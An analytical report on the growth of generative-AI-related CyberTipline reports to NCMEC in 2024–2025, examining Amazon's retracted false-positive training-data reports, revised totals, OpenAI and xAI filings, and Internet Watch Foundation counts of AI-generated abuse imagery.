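# The rise in CyberTipline reports involving generative AI, 2024–2025

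## What the CyberTipline counts, and how the AI figure changed

The CyberTipline is the US system that companies and the public use to report suspected online sexual exploitation of children. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, has run it since 1998. Since January 2023, NCMEC has separately counted reports with some link to generative AI, software that produces new images, video, audio or text on request.

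NCMEC counted 4,700 CyberTipline reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. For 2025, it first announced 1.5 million in *The Work Never Stops* (2026), but later cut the figure to "more than 400,000" on its *Generative AI (GAI)* page. Amazon's reports account for almost all of the difference. The company had filed about 1.1 million reports from scans of its training data (the text, images and video used to build an AI model). Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that 99.6% of these reports were false positives, files its scanner had wrongly flagged as abuse material, and it retracted those reports.

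### From provider to police

Companies file almost every report. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports of all kinds, 21,181,300 of them from providers (online companies such as social networks, cloud storage services and AI developers) and 170,193 from the public. More than 2,000 providers have registered to report, but only about 300 filed reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three quarters of the total. A change of practice at one large company can therefore move the national figure.

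Providers' duty to report comes from section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* reproduces the text now in force. A provider must report an apparent offence involving child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child, "as soon as reasonably possible" after it has "actual knowledge" of the offence. It may also report an offence that seems only planned or imminent, but does not have to. Under subsection (f), a provider does not have to monitor users or "search, screen, or scan" for offences, a phrase Congress substituted for "seek" in 2018. Companies must still report any offences they learn of by scanning, but one that scans nothing may have very little to report.

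The U.S. Code (2022) also leaves the contents of a report to "the sole discretion of the provider". It lists information the provider may include, such as the identity of the person involved. Senator Charles Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, wrote to NCMEC in March that about 10% of the reports in 2024 had too little information for NCMEC to tell where the offence had taken place.

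Congress widened providers' reporting duty in May 2024 with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), or REPORT Act. Providers must now also report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, and must keep the contents of each report for a year instead of 90 days. For a provider with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report rose from $150,000 to $850,000, and for a later one from $300,000 to $1 million. The Act does not mention AI, so it cannot directly account for the AI figure, but it gives an idea of how strongly CyberTipline totals respond to rule changes. Providers filed 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, a rise that NCMEC attributes to the Act.

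When a report arrives, NCMEC's systems first check its files against those that staff have already reviewed. In this process, called hash matching, software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, for each file and looks for it in a list of hashes of known CSAM. Analysts can then focus on newer material, which they label by type of content and the child's apparent age. NCMEC also tries to work out where the offence took place so that it can send the report to the right police force.

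NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location. It calls a report "informational" if the company supplied too little information, or if the imagery has circulated so widely that NCMEC has received it many times before. Police have access to both kinds. Recipients in the United States include the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces and federal agencies. However, 77% of the 2025 reports concerned uploads by users abroad, and NCMEC works with police in 170 countries and territories. In 2025 it counted 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports. The sum exceeds the 21.3 million reports it received, probably because one report can go to several jurisdictions.

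### What makes a report AI-related

In October 2023, the reporting form gained an option to mark a file as AI-generated. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, published in January 2026, quotes the definition in NCMEC's technical documentation: "The file contains content that is believed to be Generative Artificial Intelligence." By that definition, the mark applies to a file whose content is believed to have been made by AI.

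Pfefferkorn and a colleague interviewed NCMEC, AI companies and other providers for a study of AI-generated CSAM, meaning CSAM made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it depicts a real child. They learned that providers tick the "Generative AI" box for various reasons, not only when they find such material. Some have found known CSAM in training data. Others have caught a user prompting an AI tool for CSAM or uploading an existing abuse image to one. Providers can explain which of these happened in a free-text field, but they can also leave it empty.

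NCMEC's own tally is at least as broad. It includes every report with a "nexus" to generative AI, which NCMEC describes as covering images and videos its staff have labelled AI-generated, as well as other files, chats and activity in which AI played some part. So an AI-related report need not involve AI-generated CSAM.

Labelling by NCMEC's staff matters because providers do so little of it. Between January 2023 and December 2025, staff categorised more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while providers marked just over 11,000. NCMEC offers this as evidence that companies under-label, which seems right. But so few marked files cannot explain why 1.5 million reports were placed in the AI category in 2025. Pfefferkorn assumes that Amazon ticked the box on each of its reports, yet NCMEC told her that those reports did not include the file in question, or even its hash. Amazon filed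 them through a separate account, Amazon AI Services, and NCMEC may have counted everything from that account. It is not clear which explanation is correct.

A report is one submission and can contain many files or none, so the number of reports also doesn't show how many files, unique images or victims there are. In the first half of 2024, a little over 7,000 AI-related reports contained more than 20,000 files of AI-generated CSAM, according to *Briefly*, an NCMEC policy paper on AI services. Many files are copies. Only 48% of the 29.4 million images that providers submitted in 2025 across all categories were unique, and images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. The number of known victims is far smaller. NCMEC counts more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-generated CSAM for 2024 and 2025 together, but the true number is surely higher because identifying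 a child from an image is hard.

The number of offences is even harder to determine. One person can be the subject of hundreds of reports, and two companies can report the same person. Someone who runs a downloaded image generator on a home computer may never be reported, because no provider can detect it.

### The figures and their revisions

NCMEC's numbers for 2025 came out in stages, some through the press. The first, 485,000 reports for January to June, appeared in a New York Times article that also ran in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). Two months later, NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025) gave 440,419 for the same six months. NBC News then reported more than 1 million for January to September. A Bloomberg investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse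 material* (2026), also gave "more than 1 million", but for the full year.

| Period | AI-related reports | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | NCMEC, current page |
| 2024 | 67,000 | NCMEC, current page; in the press by July 2025 |
| January–June 2024 | 6,835 | NCMEC, September 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 485,000 | New York Times in The Star, July 2025 |
| January–June 2025 | 440,419 | NCMEC, September 2025 |
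| January–September 2025 | over 1 million | NBC News |
| 2025 | more than 1 million | Bloomberg in The Star, January 2026 |
| 2025 | 1.5 million | NCMEC, March 2026 |
| 2025 | more than 400,000 | NCMEC, by August 2026 |

NCMEC has not specifically explained why the two half-year figures differ, and its September statement does not mention the 485,000. A general note on its policy website warns that CyberTipline data "is never fully fixed" because companies add information after filing and analysts reclassify files, for instance when an image turns out to be AI-generated. Such changes could well explain the difference, but they would have to involve more than a few reports. The New York Times article attributed 380,000 reports to Amazon and 75,000 to OpenAI, a combined 455,000, which is more than NCMEC's total in September. Either NCMEC had removed reports by at least one of the two companies,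 or the figures measured slightly different things.

The newspaper that published the 485,000 figure was also unclear about what it included. Its article described them all as reports of AI-generated CSAM. A day later, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts, the newspaper issued a correction saying they included attempts to create such material. The correction still didn't mention Amazon's training data.

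The cut from 1.5 million to "more than 400,000" also came without a stated reason, but Amazon's retractions would account for it. Amazon retracted 1,093,671 reports and kept 4,376 as confirmed CSAM. Subtracting the retracted reports from 1.5 million leaves about 406,000.

On NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* page, the number of non-Amazon reports for which NCMEC could not tell what part AI had played also rose, from "more than 133,000" in an earlier version to "more than 200,000" in the current one. NCMEC sorts the other non-Amazon reports into five kinds of AI use, and those five numbers did not change. The increase looks like bookkeeping rather than a discovery of new cases, because the lines in the earlier version, including Amazon's, added up to only about 1.43 million. That was some 70,000 short of the stated total, and the larger figure roughly closes the gap. The line for CSAM in training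 data stayed at "12,000+", although Amazon's 4,376 confirmed reports would seem to belong there.

NCMEC has not made the revision in its other publications. Its annual CyberTipline report for 2025 still lists 1.5 million, with a note that Amazon's share contained nothing police could act on. NCMEC has not corrected the half-year figure either, so its published count for the first six months of 2025 (440,419) is about as large as its revised count for the full year. Subtracting Amazon's 380,000 would reduce the half-year count to between 60,000 and 105,000, depending on the starting total. The press does seem to have adopted the lower annual figure, which EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) was using in mid-November.

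Reports involving generative AI rose 22-fold from 2024 to 2025 on the original figure (67,000 to 1.5 million), but 6-fold on the revised one (67,000 to 400,000). They had risen about 14-fold the year before, from 4,700 to 67,000. The growth rate therefore increased in 2025 on the original figure and fell on the revised one, although the revised increase of over 330,000 reports was still much larger than the increase in 2024.

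Even the 6-fold figure is uncertain, because nobody has publicly rechecked the 2024 count it starts from. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024, but Amazon's review covered only 2025. It is unclear how many of those 2024 reports NCMEC counted as AI-related, or how many were false positives. In the extreme case that NCMEC counted all of them as AI-related and all were false positives, the true 2024 count would be nearer 36,000 and the growth about 11-fold.

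AI-related reports are a small share of all CyberTipline reports by either count. The original 1.5 million would be 7% of the 21.3 million reports in 2025, and 400,000 is a little under 2%. The 21.3 million appears to include the reports that Amazon later retracted. Without them, the total would be about 20.3 million and the AI-related share would be 2%, up from roughly 0.3% in 2024.

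## The case that the surge was mostly a product of reporting practice

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has made the fullest case that the surge mostly reflected how companies report. She argues that the count depends on what companies scan, how sure they want to be before reporting, and which boxes they tick on the form. In 2025 Amazon scanned a huge amount of web data and reported every possible match. Those reports went into the AI category, although by Amazon's account none involved an AI-generated image.

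### How the half-year figure became a "flood"

In July 2025, The New York Times published NCMEC's count for the first half of the year under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". In the version The Star reprinted, the reporters wrote that Amazon had "reported 380,000 incidents of AI-generated child sexual abuse material". Even after a correction the next day, the article was misleading about Amazon's reports, which made up most of the total.

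When the newspaper asked Amazon for comment, the company pointed to reports on its website, which contained a clue. In its report for 2024, Amazon wrote that it had "automatically detected and reported 30,744 pieces of content" to keep CSAM out of the datasets for its language models and to host other models responsibly. Amazon did not say that the material was not AI-generated, and the connection was easy to miss. Pfefferkorn, who had just finished a study of AI-generated CSAM, spent six months wondering what the 380,000 reports were.

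Meanwhile, Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* repeated the newspaper's claim of a flood. Less than two weeks after the article, Senator Cornyn's press release *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) cited "nearly half a million incidents" as a sign that AI-generated material had "proliferated at an alarming rate". The bill would encourage AI developers to screen their training data for known CSAM, but the figure its sponsors cited came mostly from a company that already did this.

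NCMEC did not correct the impression. Pfefferkorn grants that NCMEC's September statement was more careful than the newspaper's article, but in it NCMEC called the increase alarming and gave no breakdown.

Bloomberg published the explanation in late January 2026, in an investigation that also appeared in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training*. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that none of the company's reports were of AI-generated material and that about 99.97% came from scanning "non-proprietary training data". Pfefferkorn wrote to NCMEC the same day. She pointed out that at least 78% of the half-year reports had involved no AI-generated CSAM, since Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 485,000.

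The American figure did not show what the newspaper and the senators took it to show. The newspaper had other grounds for alarm, though. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British nonprofit that collects reports of abuse imagery, had found a steep rise in AI-generated videos, and its count does not depend on Amazon's reports.

### What providers mean by the AI option

Pfefferkorn had reason to doubt the figure from the start. In May 2025, she and Shelby Grossman had published the Stanford interview study of AI-generated CSAM. *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the 52 interviews conducted between June 2024 and February 2025, including eight with staff at online platforms and three with staff at NCMEC. About five months before the half-year figure appeared, NCMEC staff told the researchers how ambiguous the "Generative AI" box was.

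Interviewees also explained why providers would rather report too much than too little. Pfefferkorn summarises the interviews in *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act*, a Techdirt article about a Senate bill. One platform employee told the researchers, "All companies are reporting everything to NCMEC for fear of missing something." The law punishes a provider that knowingly fails to report, while a mistaken report has little consequence for the provider, and NCMEC and the police have to deal with it. Many providers also let software file a report whenever a file matches a known hash, without anyone viewing the file first.

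All of this fits Amazon's behaviour well. The same interviews also help explain why providers mark so few files as AI-generated. Platforms generally report the CSAM they find without systematically determining whether AI made it, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Moderators have long queues, and some platforms don't want staff to spend extra time studying disturbing images. Others worry that police will set aside a report marked as AI when the child in it is real and in danger. Reporting practice can therefore hide AI-generated CSAM as well as inflate the AI category.

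The platform staff also believed that AI-generated CSAM was still rare on their services. That supports Pfefferkorn's view only weakly, because the researchers spoke to eight people, found most of their interviewees through existing contacts, and finished before nearly all of the 2025 reports came in.

### How Amazon's scan worked

Amazon collects public web data to build its foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind its AI products. Before training, it checks the data against a list of hashes of known CSAM involving real victims. This scan would miss most new AI-generated images because their hashes would not be on the list.

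The simplest kind of hash matches only an identical file, so it misses a copy that someone has cropped or compressed. To catch altered copies, other tools give similar pictures similar hashes and accept any match within a threshold that the operator sets. Amazon has not published its setting or named its tool, but its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it used an "over-inclusive threshold", which yields "a high percentage of false positives".

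Amazon removed every match from the training data and then reported it through its Amazon AI Services account. It seems to have used the same loose threshold for both. That threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, since discarding a million harmless pictures from a collection of billions would hardly make the model worse, but it makes much less sense for reporting suspected crimes. By contrast, human reviewers verify matches at Amazon Photos, the company's storage service for customers, which reported 21,437 images in 2025.

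Human review of the training data came only after Amazon had filed its reports. By the time of its April letter to Senator Grassley, Amazon (2026) had confirmed only 4,376 of its 1,098,047 reports as CSAM and had retracted the rest. Pfefferkorn at first assumed, in her original letter to NCMEC, that all 380,000 reports from the half-year were matches with known CSAM, but she added a day later that many might not be CSAM at all.

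The 99.6% figure is Amazon's own finding, and the company has a motive to show that its training data contained little CSAM. Its letter does not explain how reviewers judged more than a million files. But NCMEC's lower count suggests that the center has accepted the retractions.

### Why almost every match was wrong

If a scanner is looking for something rare enough, 99.6% of its matches can be wrong even when the scanner is very accurate.

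Amazon has said only that it scanned "billions of pieces" of content. As a hypothetical example, it might have scanned 5 billion files, 5,000 of which were known CSAM. If its scanner found all of those but also wrongly flagged 0.02% of the harmless files, it would have flagged about 1 million harmless files, and 99.5% of its matches would have been false.

The assumption of one in a million is a guess, but probably a reasonable one. Stanford researchers found more than 3,000 likely CSAM entries in LAION-5B, a public dataset of over 5 billion image links. Senator Cornyn noted this finding when he presented the bill.

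A better scanner helps, though it has to be much better. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only the error rate.

| Assumed error rate on harmless files | False matches | True matches | Share of matches that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 67% |
| 1 in 50 million | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

If a fraction *p* of the files are CSAM, and the scanner finds all of them but wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the rest, then the share of matches that are correct is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*). This share does not depend on the number of files, so false matches dominate whenever *f* is much larger than *p*, even in a small collection. The number of false matches does grow with the number of files, so a tiny error rate across billions of files produces a million reports.

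Amazon's actual error rate depends on how many files "billions" refers to. With 1,093,671 false positives, the rate would be about 1 in 1,800 if there were 2 billion files and 1 in 9,100 if there were 10 billion.

The best argument for the reporting-practice view is that Amazon's report count depends on how much data it scans. If Amazon had scanned twice as much similar data with the same settings, it would have filed about twice as many reports, and the national count of AI-related reports would have risen by another million without any change in abuse. Its reports from AI work rose about 36-fold from 2024 to 2025. Amazon has not said how much of that rise came from scanning more data and how much, if any, came from a change in its detection threshold.

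### The quarrel between NCMEC and Amazon

NCMEC complained that Amazon had overwhelmed it with unusable reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that Amazon gave almost no information about where the material came from, who had shared it or whether it was still online. NCMEC later told Senator Grassley that none of the 1.1 million reports had enough detail to act on. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026), NCMEC also quoted an Amazon representative as saying that the company's systems "were intentionally designed not to collect or retain information" about the content or the user.

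In response, Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that when it set up the channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that it would not have enough information for actionable reports because the data came from third parties. Amazon said it used a separate channel so that these reports would not dilute its other reports.

Both accounts can be true, because they concern different problems. Amazon says it warned NCMEC about missing detail, whereas NCMEC says it learned about the false positives only in January 2026, about a week before it wrote to Pfefferkorn. In its statement to Engadget, Amazon does not claim to have warned NCMEC about the false positives any earlier. The missing detail probably also hid the false positives, because without the file or its hash, NCMEC could not check whether a match was right.

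Amazon said in January that it did not have the data for an actionable report because of how it sourced its material. By April, its staff had reviewed all the reports and given NCMEC the web addresses of the confirmed CSAM, where available. At least some of the missing information was therefore recoverable, and providing it sooner could have helped get real abuse images taken down months earlier.

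NCMEC's reports from Amazon AI Services rose from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000 a day in early 2025. Pfefferkorn asks whether anyone at NCMEC called Amazon to find out why. Amazon helps to fund NCMEC and has a seat on its board. If Amazon did explain in 2024 that it was scanning third-party data, NCMEC had good reason to doubt the newspaper's description of the 380,000 reports as AI-generated CSAM, and could have said so. NCMEC's complaints include a failure to disclose or explain the training-data detections, so it may dispute how much Amazon told it.

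### How much of the surge this explains

Amazon's false positives make up 73% of the original 1.5 million reports and 76% of the increase over 2024. Reporting practice explains that part of the surge, but it may not explain the remaining 400,000 or so reports.

A comparison that excludes Amazon's reports from the 2025 count should also exclude them from the 2024 count, if they are in it. The 2024 count probably includes the 30,759 reports that Amazon AI Services filed that year, though no published breakdown confirms this. NCMEC counted Amazon's 2025 reports as AI-related, and they came through the same account. The timing also fits. NCMEC was receiving about 450 AI-related reports a month in early 2024 and received 6,835 in the first half of the year, which leaves about 60,000 for the second half, almost nine times as many. A new channel with 30,759 reports would account for about half of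 those.

If the count includes Amazon's 2024 reports, reports from all other sources grew about 11-fold rather than 6-fold, which weakens the view that the surge came mostly from Amazon. Amazon's reports also can't explain all of the rise within 2024. Even if they all arrived in the second half of the year, other sources filed about 29,000 reports in those six months, more than four times the total for the first half.

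Some of the case for low numbers rests on a remark by McNulty that cannot be literally true. Bloomberg reported her as saying that, apart from Amazon's, the AI-related reports NCMEC received in 2025 came in "really, really small volumes" and included details that police could use. But OpenAI alone filed 75,000 reports in the first half of the year, by the New York Times's count, and NCMEC later published a figure of about 400,000 that excluded Amazon's false positives. Some reports also lacked usable details. NCMEC told the Senate Judiciary Committee that more than 90% of the reports from X.AI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, were at first not actionable.

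McNulty more likely meant only reports about training data. The words "AI-related reports" are Bloomberg's paraphrase, and the article was about training data. Bloomberg also cites a senior NCMEC official as saying that the other companies that scanned such data had together made "a handful of reports". Google and OpenAI told Bloomberg that they had found potential CSAM in training data and reported it. Meta said it scans too but didn't say whether it had found anything. Anthropic said it scans and has had nothing to report.

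Even this reading does not fit perfectly, because NCMEC now counts more than 12,000 reports of CSAM that companies said they had found in training data. That is far fewer than Amazon's 1.1 million, but more than a handful. Perhaps NCMEC had not finished sorting its 2025 reports when McNulty spoke.

Pfefferkorn interpreted the remark broadly and concluded that reports of AI-generated CSAM were "very low-volume", and Techdirt agreed. Amazon's explanation alone does not support that conclusion. Even without Amazon's reports, the count for the first half of 2025 was between 60,000 and 105,000, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024.

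## The case that abuse involving AI did grow

NCMEC now counts more than 400,000 AI-related reports for 2025, still roughly six times its count for 2024. NCMEC sees real growth in abuse behind the rise, and its annual CyberTipline report describes "the increasing role of generative AI in enabling and scaling child sexual exploitation".

The view that abuse involving AI grew does not depend on Amazon's training-data reports. Most of the other reports probably came from AI developers that caught their own users, and those developers filed even more in 2026. NCMEC's analysts have labelled many AI-generated files that the companies did not mark, and a British organisation with its own analysts has also found more AI-generated CSAM.

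### What the remaining reports describe

NCMEC sorts these reports into five kinds of AI use and an unexplained remainder. It gives every number as a minimum, so the shares below are approximate.

| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 | Share of 400,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 3% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 2% |
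| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ | 8% |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | 145,000+ | 36% |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 1% |
| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | 200,000+ | 50% |

With the remainder raised from 133,000 to 200,000, the minimums add up to 397,000, and rounding could easily account for the rest of the total.

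NCMEC's annual report also says that more than 182,000 reports involved offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. It does not explain how it got this number, but 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000 add up to exactly 182,000. About four fifths of the total therefore comes from the 145,000 reports about CSAM files and AI tools, and it is not clear that all of those involved an attempt to generate anything.

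In March, NCMEC described these 145,000 reports as cases of users "using AI tools to alter or manipulate CSAM files without prompts". On its current page, NCMEC uses looser wording, saying that users "engage or alter" a file "without text prompts included". Altering an abuse image with AI produces AI-generated CSAM, but engaging with one may not. For example, OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) reports that some people upload CSAM to ChatGPT and ask for a detailed description of it. The phrase about prompts could mean that the user typed nothing, or that the company left the prompt out of its report. In the second case, NCMEC knows only that someone gave an abuse file to an AI tool, and has to guess why.

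Only about 37,000 reports clearly concern AI-generated CSAM, and 30,000 of those describe attempts, which the model may have refused. The 145,000 reports of uploads still matter, because anyone who uploads CSAM to an AI tool already possesses it, which is a crime whatever the tool does next. But these reports are better evidence that offenders use AI than that AI is producing more abuse imagery. A few years ago, a cloud storage company might have reported some of the same people for the same files.

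NCMEC has not published such a breakdown for 2024, so it is impossible to say which of these kinds of report grew, or by how much.

### Who filed them

OpenAI filed 947 CyberTipline reports in the first half of 2024. By its own count, it filed 75,027 in the first half of 2025, concerning 74,559 pieces of content. MediaPost, citing Wired, describes this as a rise of about 80 times. The latest figures on OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page are 126,597 reports and 126,226 pieces of content for the first half of 2026. Reports rose 69% in that year, a large increase but a much smaller one in percentage terms than the year before.

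xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has grown faster of late. In an April letter to Senator Grassley, Fernández (2026), who heads the company's government affairs in the Americas, wrote that xAI had filed over 135,000 reports in 2025 and over 127,000 so far in 2026. The daily average rose from about 370 to more than 1,100, although some of the 2026 reports may be resubmissions of incomplete ones from the year before.

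OpenAI and xAI probably account for most of the 400,000 reports. If OpenAI's total for the second half of 2025 was between its totals for the first halves of 2025 and 2026, it filed between 150,000 and 200,000 reports in 2025. Adding xAI's reports brings the total to between 285,000 and 335,000.

However, a company's total may include reports that are not AI-related. Neither company says how many of its reports NCMEC placed in the AI category. NCMEC may have left out some of OpenAI's reports, since Amazon's and OpenAI's reports for the first half of 2025 add up to more than NCMEC's September count for those months.

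xAI may also be behind much of the unexplained remainder. NCMEC found more than 90% of its reports unusable at first, and NCMEC lists it among the companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to locate the offence. Two other AI companies, Character Technologies and Invoke AI, are on the same list. A report can lack a location and still explain what the user did with the AI, so this is only a guess. If it is right, though, many of the 200,000 reports concern people misusing a chatbot or image generator, and NCMEC's critics should not dismiss them as a box that someone ticked for no clear reason.

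The growth seems to have come in the second half of the year. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC had counted between 60,000 and 105,000 by the end of June, so about 300,000 or more must have come after that, unless NCMEC has since added many reports to its first-half count. Pfefferkorn's criticism of the half-year figure was correct, but it is of little use in judging the later reports.

### More abuse or more detection

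A company's report count is roughly the product of four things:

reports = users × offences per user × share of offences detected × reports per detected offence

An 80-fold rise could come from many combinations of changes in the number of users, offences per user and the likelihood of catching an offence. For example, if OpenAI's users had quadrupled and it had become five times as likely to catch an offence, offences per user would also have had to quadruple. If it had instead become 20 times as likely to catch one, offences per user need not have risen at all. These numbers are made up, and only OpenAI has the data to replace them with real ones.

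There are three obvious explanations for the rise other than worse behaviour by the average user, and they have different implications.

- **More users.** If ChatGPT has four times as many users and the same proportion of them try to make CSAM, there are four times as many attempts. That is real growth in abuse involving AI, even though no individual user has become more likely to offend.
- **New ways to upload images.** A chatbot that accepts only text cannot receive an abuse image. Once it accepts pictures, people can use it to alter or describe them, which is a new kind of misuse. But it also lets the company detect CSAM that the user already had, so some of the additional reports reveal old offences.
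- **More review staff.** Extra reviewers find offences that the company would otherwise have missed. Any increase from this source is purely a matter of detection.

OpenAI checks uploads against hashes of known CSAM. To find newer material, it also runs a classifier, which estimates whether an unfamiliar image is CSAM. Human experts review a case only after a classifier has flagged possible abuse. The company says it reports every instance it finds, "including uploads and requests". A better classifier or a larger team can therefore raise the number of reports quickly. The slower growth after mid-2025 would fit a one-time improvement in detection followed by a steadier rise, but it would also fit slower growth in users.

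The number of reports per offence can change too. OpenAI may file several reports on the same user or the same image, and its total includes supplementary reports on the worst cases. It bans the people it reports, but some open new accounts, each of which can lead to another report.

Reports of sadistic online exploitation, in which groups push children to harm themselves or others, rose by more than 125% in 2025, and NCMEC says "enhanced industry reporting" largely drove the increase. It does not offer a similar explanation for the rise in AI-related reports, although it has at least as much reason to.

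Company reports alone can't show whether abuse involving AI grew. Counts that depend less on what companies choose to scan and report can help.

### Files and victims that NCMEC identified

The 158,000 images and videos that NCMEC's analysts labelled as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025 are better evidence of AI-generated CSAM than the report count, because NCMEC did not rely on companies to mark them. This evidence is not fully independent, since the analysts see only what companies and the public send them. The analysts can also make mistakes, and will probably miss more AI images as the images become more realistic.

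NCMEC has not divided the 158,000 files by year, but its figures allow a rough upper limit on the growth. In the first half of 2024, AI-related reports contained a little over 20,000 files of AI-generated CSAM. If the second half brought at least as many, 2024 accounts for 40,000 or more, which leaves at most 118,000 for 2025. The number of files would then have grown no more than about threefold in 2025, while reports grew sixfold. This assumes that NCMEC counted files the same way both times, but it may not have. If the 158,000 excludes repeat copies, for instance, the limit would not hold.

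The files are also a small part of NCMEC's work. Its staff labelled more than 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025, so the AI-generated ones from all three years equal about 1% of that number.

NCMEC's count of identified victims, more than 275, is the firmest evidence of harm. These are identified children, so the count can't be merely a product of changes in companies' scanning software. In many of these cases, according to NCMEC, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. But the count is weak evidence of growth, because NCMEC gives no yearly figures and is inconsistent about the period. Its page on generative AI dates the victims to 2024 and 2025, whereas its annual report says "since 2023". Both can be right only if NCMEC identified very few in 2023. The count also depends on how often police identify a child, which may have little to do with how many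 children offenders target.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's counts

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain judge each image against UK law, and the IWF's main count of AI images includes only those realistic enough to pass for photographs. That count is therefore much narrower than NCMEC's category, which can include a chat or a failed prompt.

| IWF measure | 2024 | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
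|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated CSAM | 193 | 491 | – |
| AI-generated images | about 7,000 (calculated) | 4,586 | 6,310 |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,440 | – |
| Children's reports of faked images of themselves | – | 397 | 420 |

Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery rose by 154% in 2025, according to IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But analysts found 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that year, only 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026).

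Nearly all the growth in files was in video. IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* counts 3,440 videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The 26,362% increase means little with such a small starting number, but a rise of more than 3,400 videos is hard to attribute to a change in reporting procedures. Analysts placed 65% of the videos in the most extreme legal category, compared with 23% of AI-generated images.

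The number of still images must have fallen by about a third. The 14% increase implies a 2024 total of about 7,040 files, nearly all of them images, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* gives 4,586 images for 2025. Perhaps offenders moved from images to video as the tools improved, or analysts found fewer large collections. Some creators make large sets of pictures of one child, so finding a single collection can change the annual figure considerably.

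Because 2025 was a low year for images, the most recent rise looks larger when measured against it. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), a news report based on the Guardian's coverage, says that the IWF assessed 6,310 images in the first six months of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the IWF's own 4,586. The rise is smaller compared with 2024 but still clear, since the IWF found about 90% as many images in those six months as in all of 2024. If the second half of 2026 is like the first, the year's total will be about 1.8 times that of 2024.

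The IWF's counts are imperfect too, because they depend on where its analysts look and how much time they have. Better image generators can raise the count by making more of the output realistic enough to include, or lower it by making images harder to recognise as AI-generated. IWF analysts used to notice a polished, airbrushed look, but in 2025 they also saw grainy, badly lit images that resembled ordinary photographs. AI-generated images were only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the organisation recorded that year.

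Children's own reports avoid most of these problems. In the UK, under-18s can ask the Report Remove service to take down or block sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to say they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026) counts 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026, so the rate roughly doubled. The number with imagery that analysts judged illegal went from 221 to 268.

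Company scanners do not affect these figures. But the figures depend on what the child believes, and they include images that someone edited without AI. The option to call an image fake was also new in 2025, so children may have used it less at first. The IWF also received more reports of sexual extortion in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which may mean that young people have become more willing to ask for help in general.

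Still, the IWF's measures mostly rose, and reporting habits are unlikely to explain all of the increases. Most also rose by much less than NCMEC's sixfold increase, so better detection probably accounts for a good part of the rise in CyberTipline reports. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the two organisations observe different behaviour. If a chatbot refuses a request for CSAM, OpenAI may report the request, but there is no image for the IWF to find.

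### What the counts miss

These counts are probably all too low. Thorn, a nonprofit whose detection tools OpenAI uses, called the CyberTipline's 2024 data "only the tip of the iceberg" in *What the 2024 NCMEC CyberTipline Report says about child safety* (2025). That is an opinion rather than an estimate, but there are good reasons to believe it.

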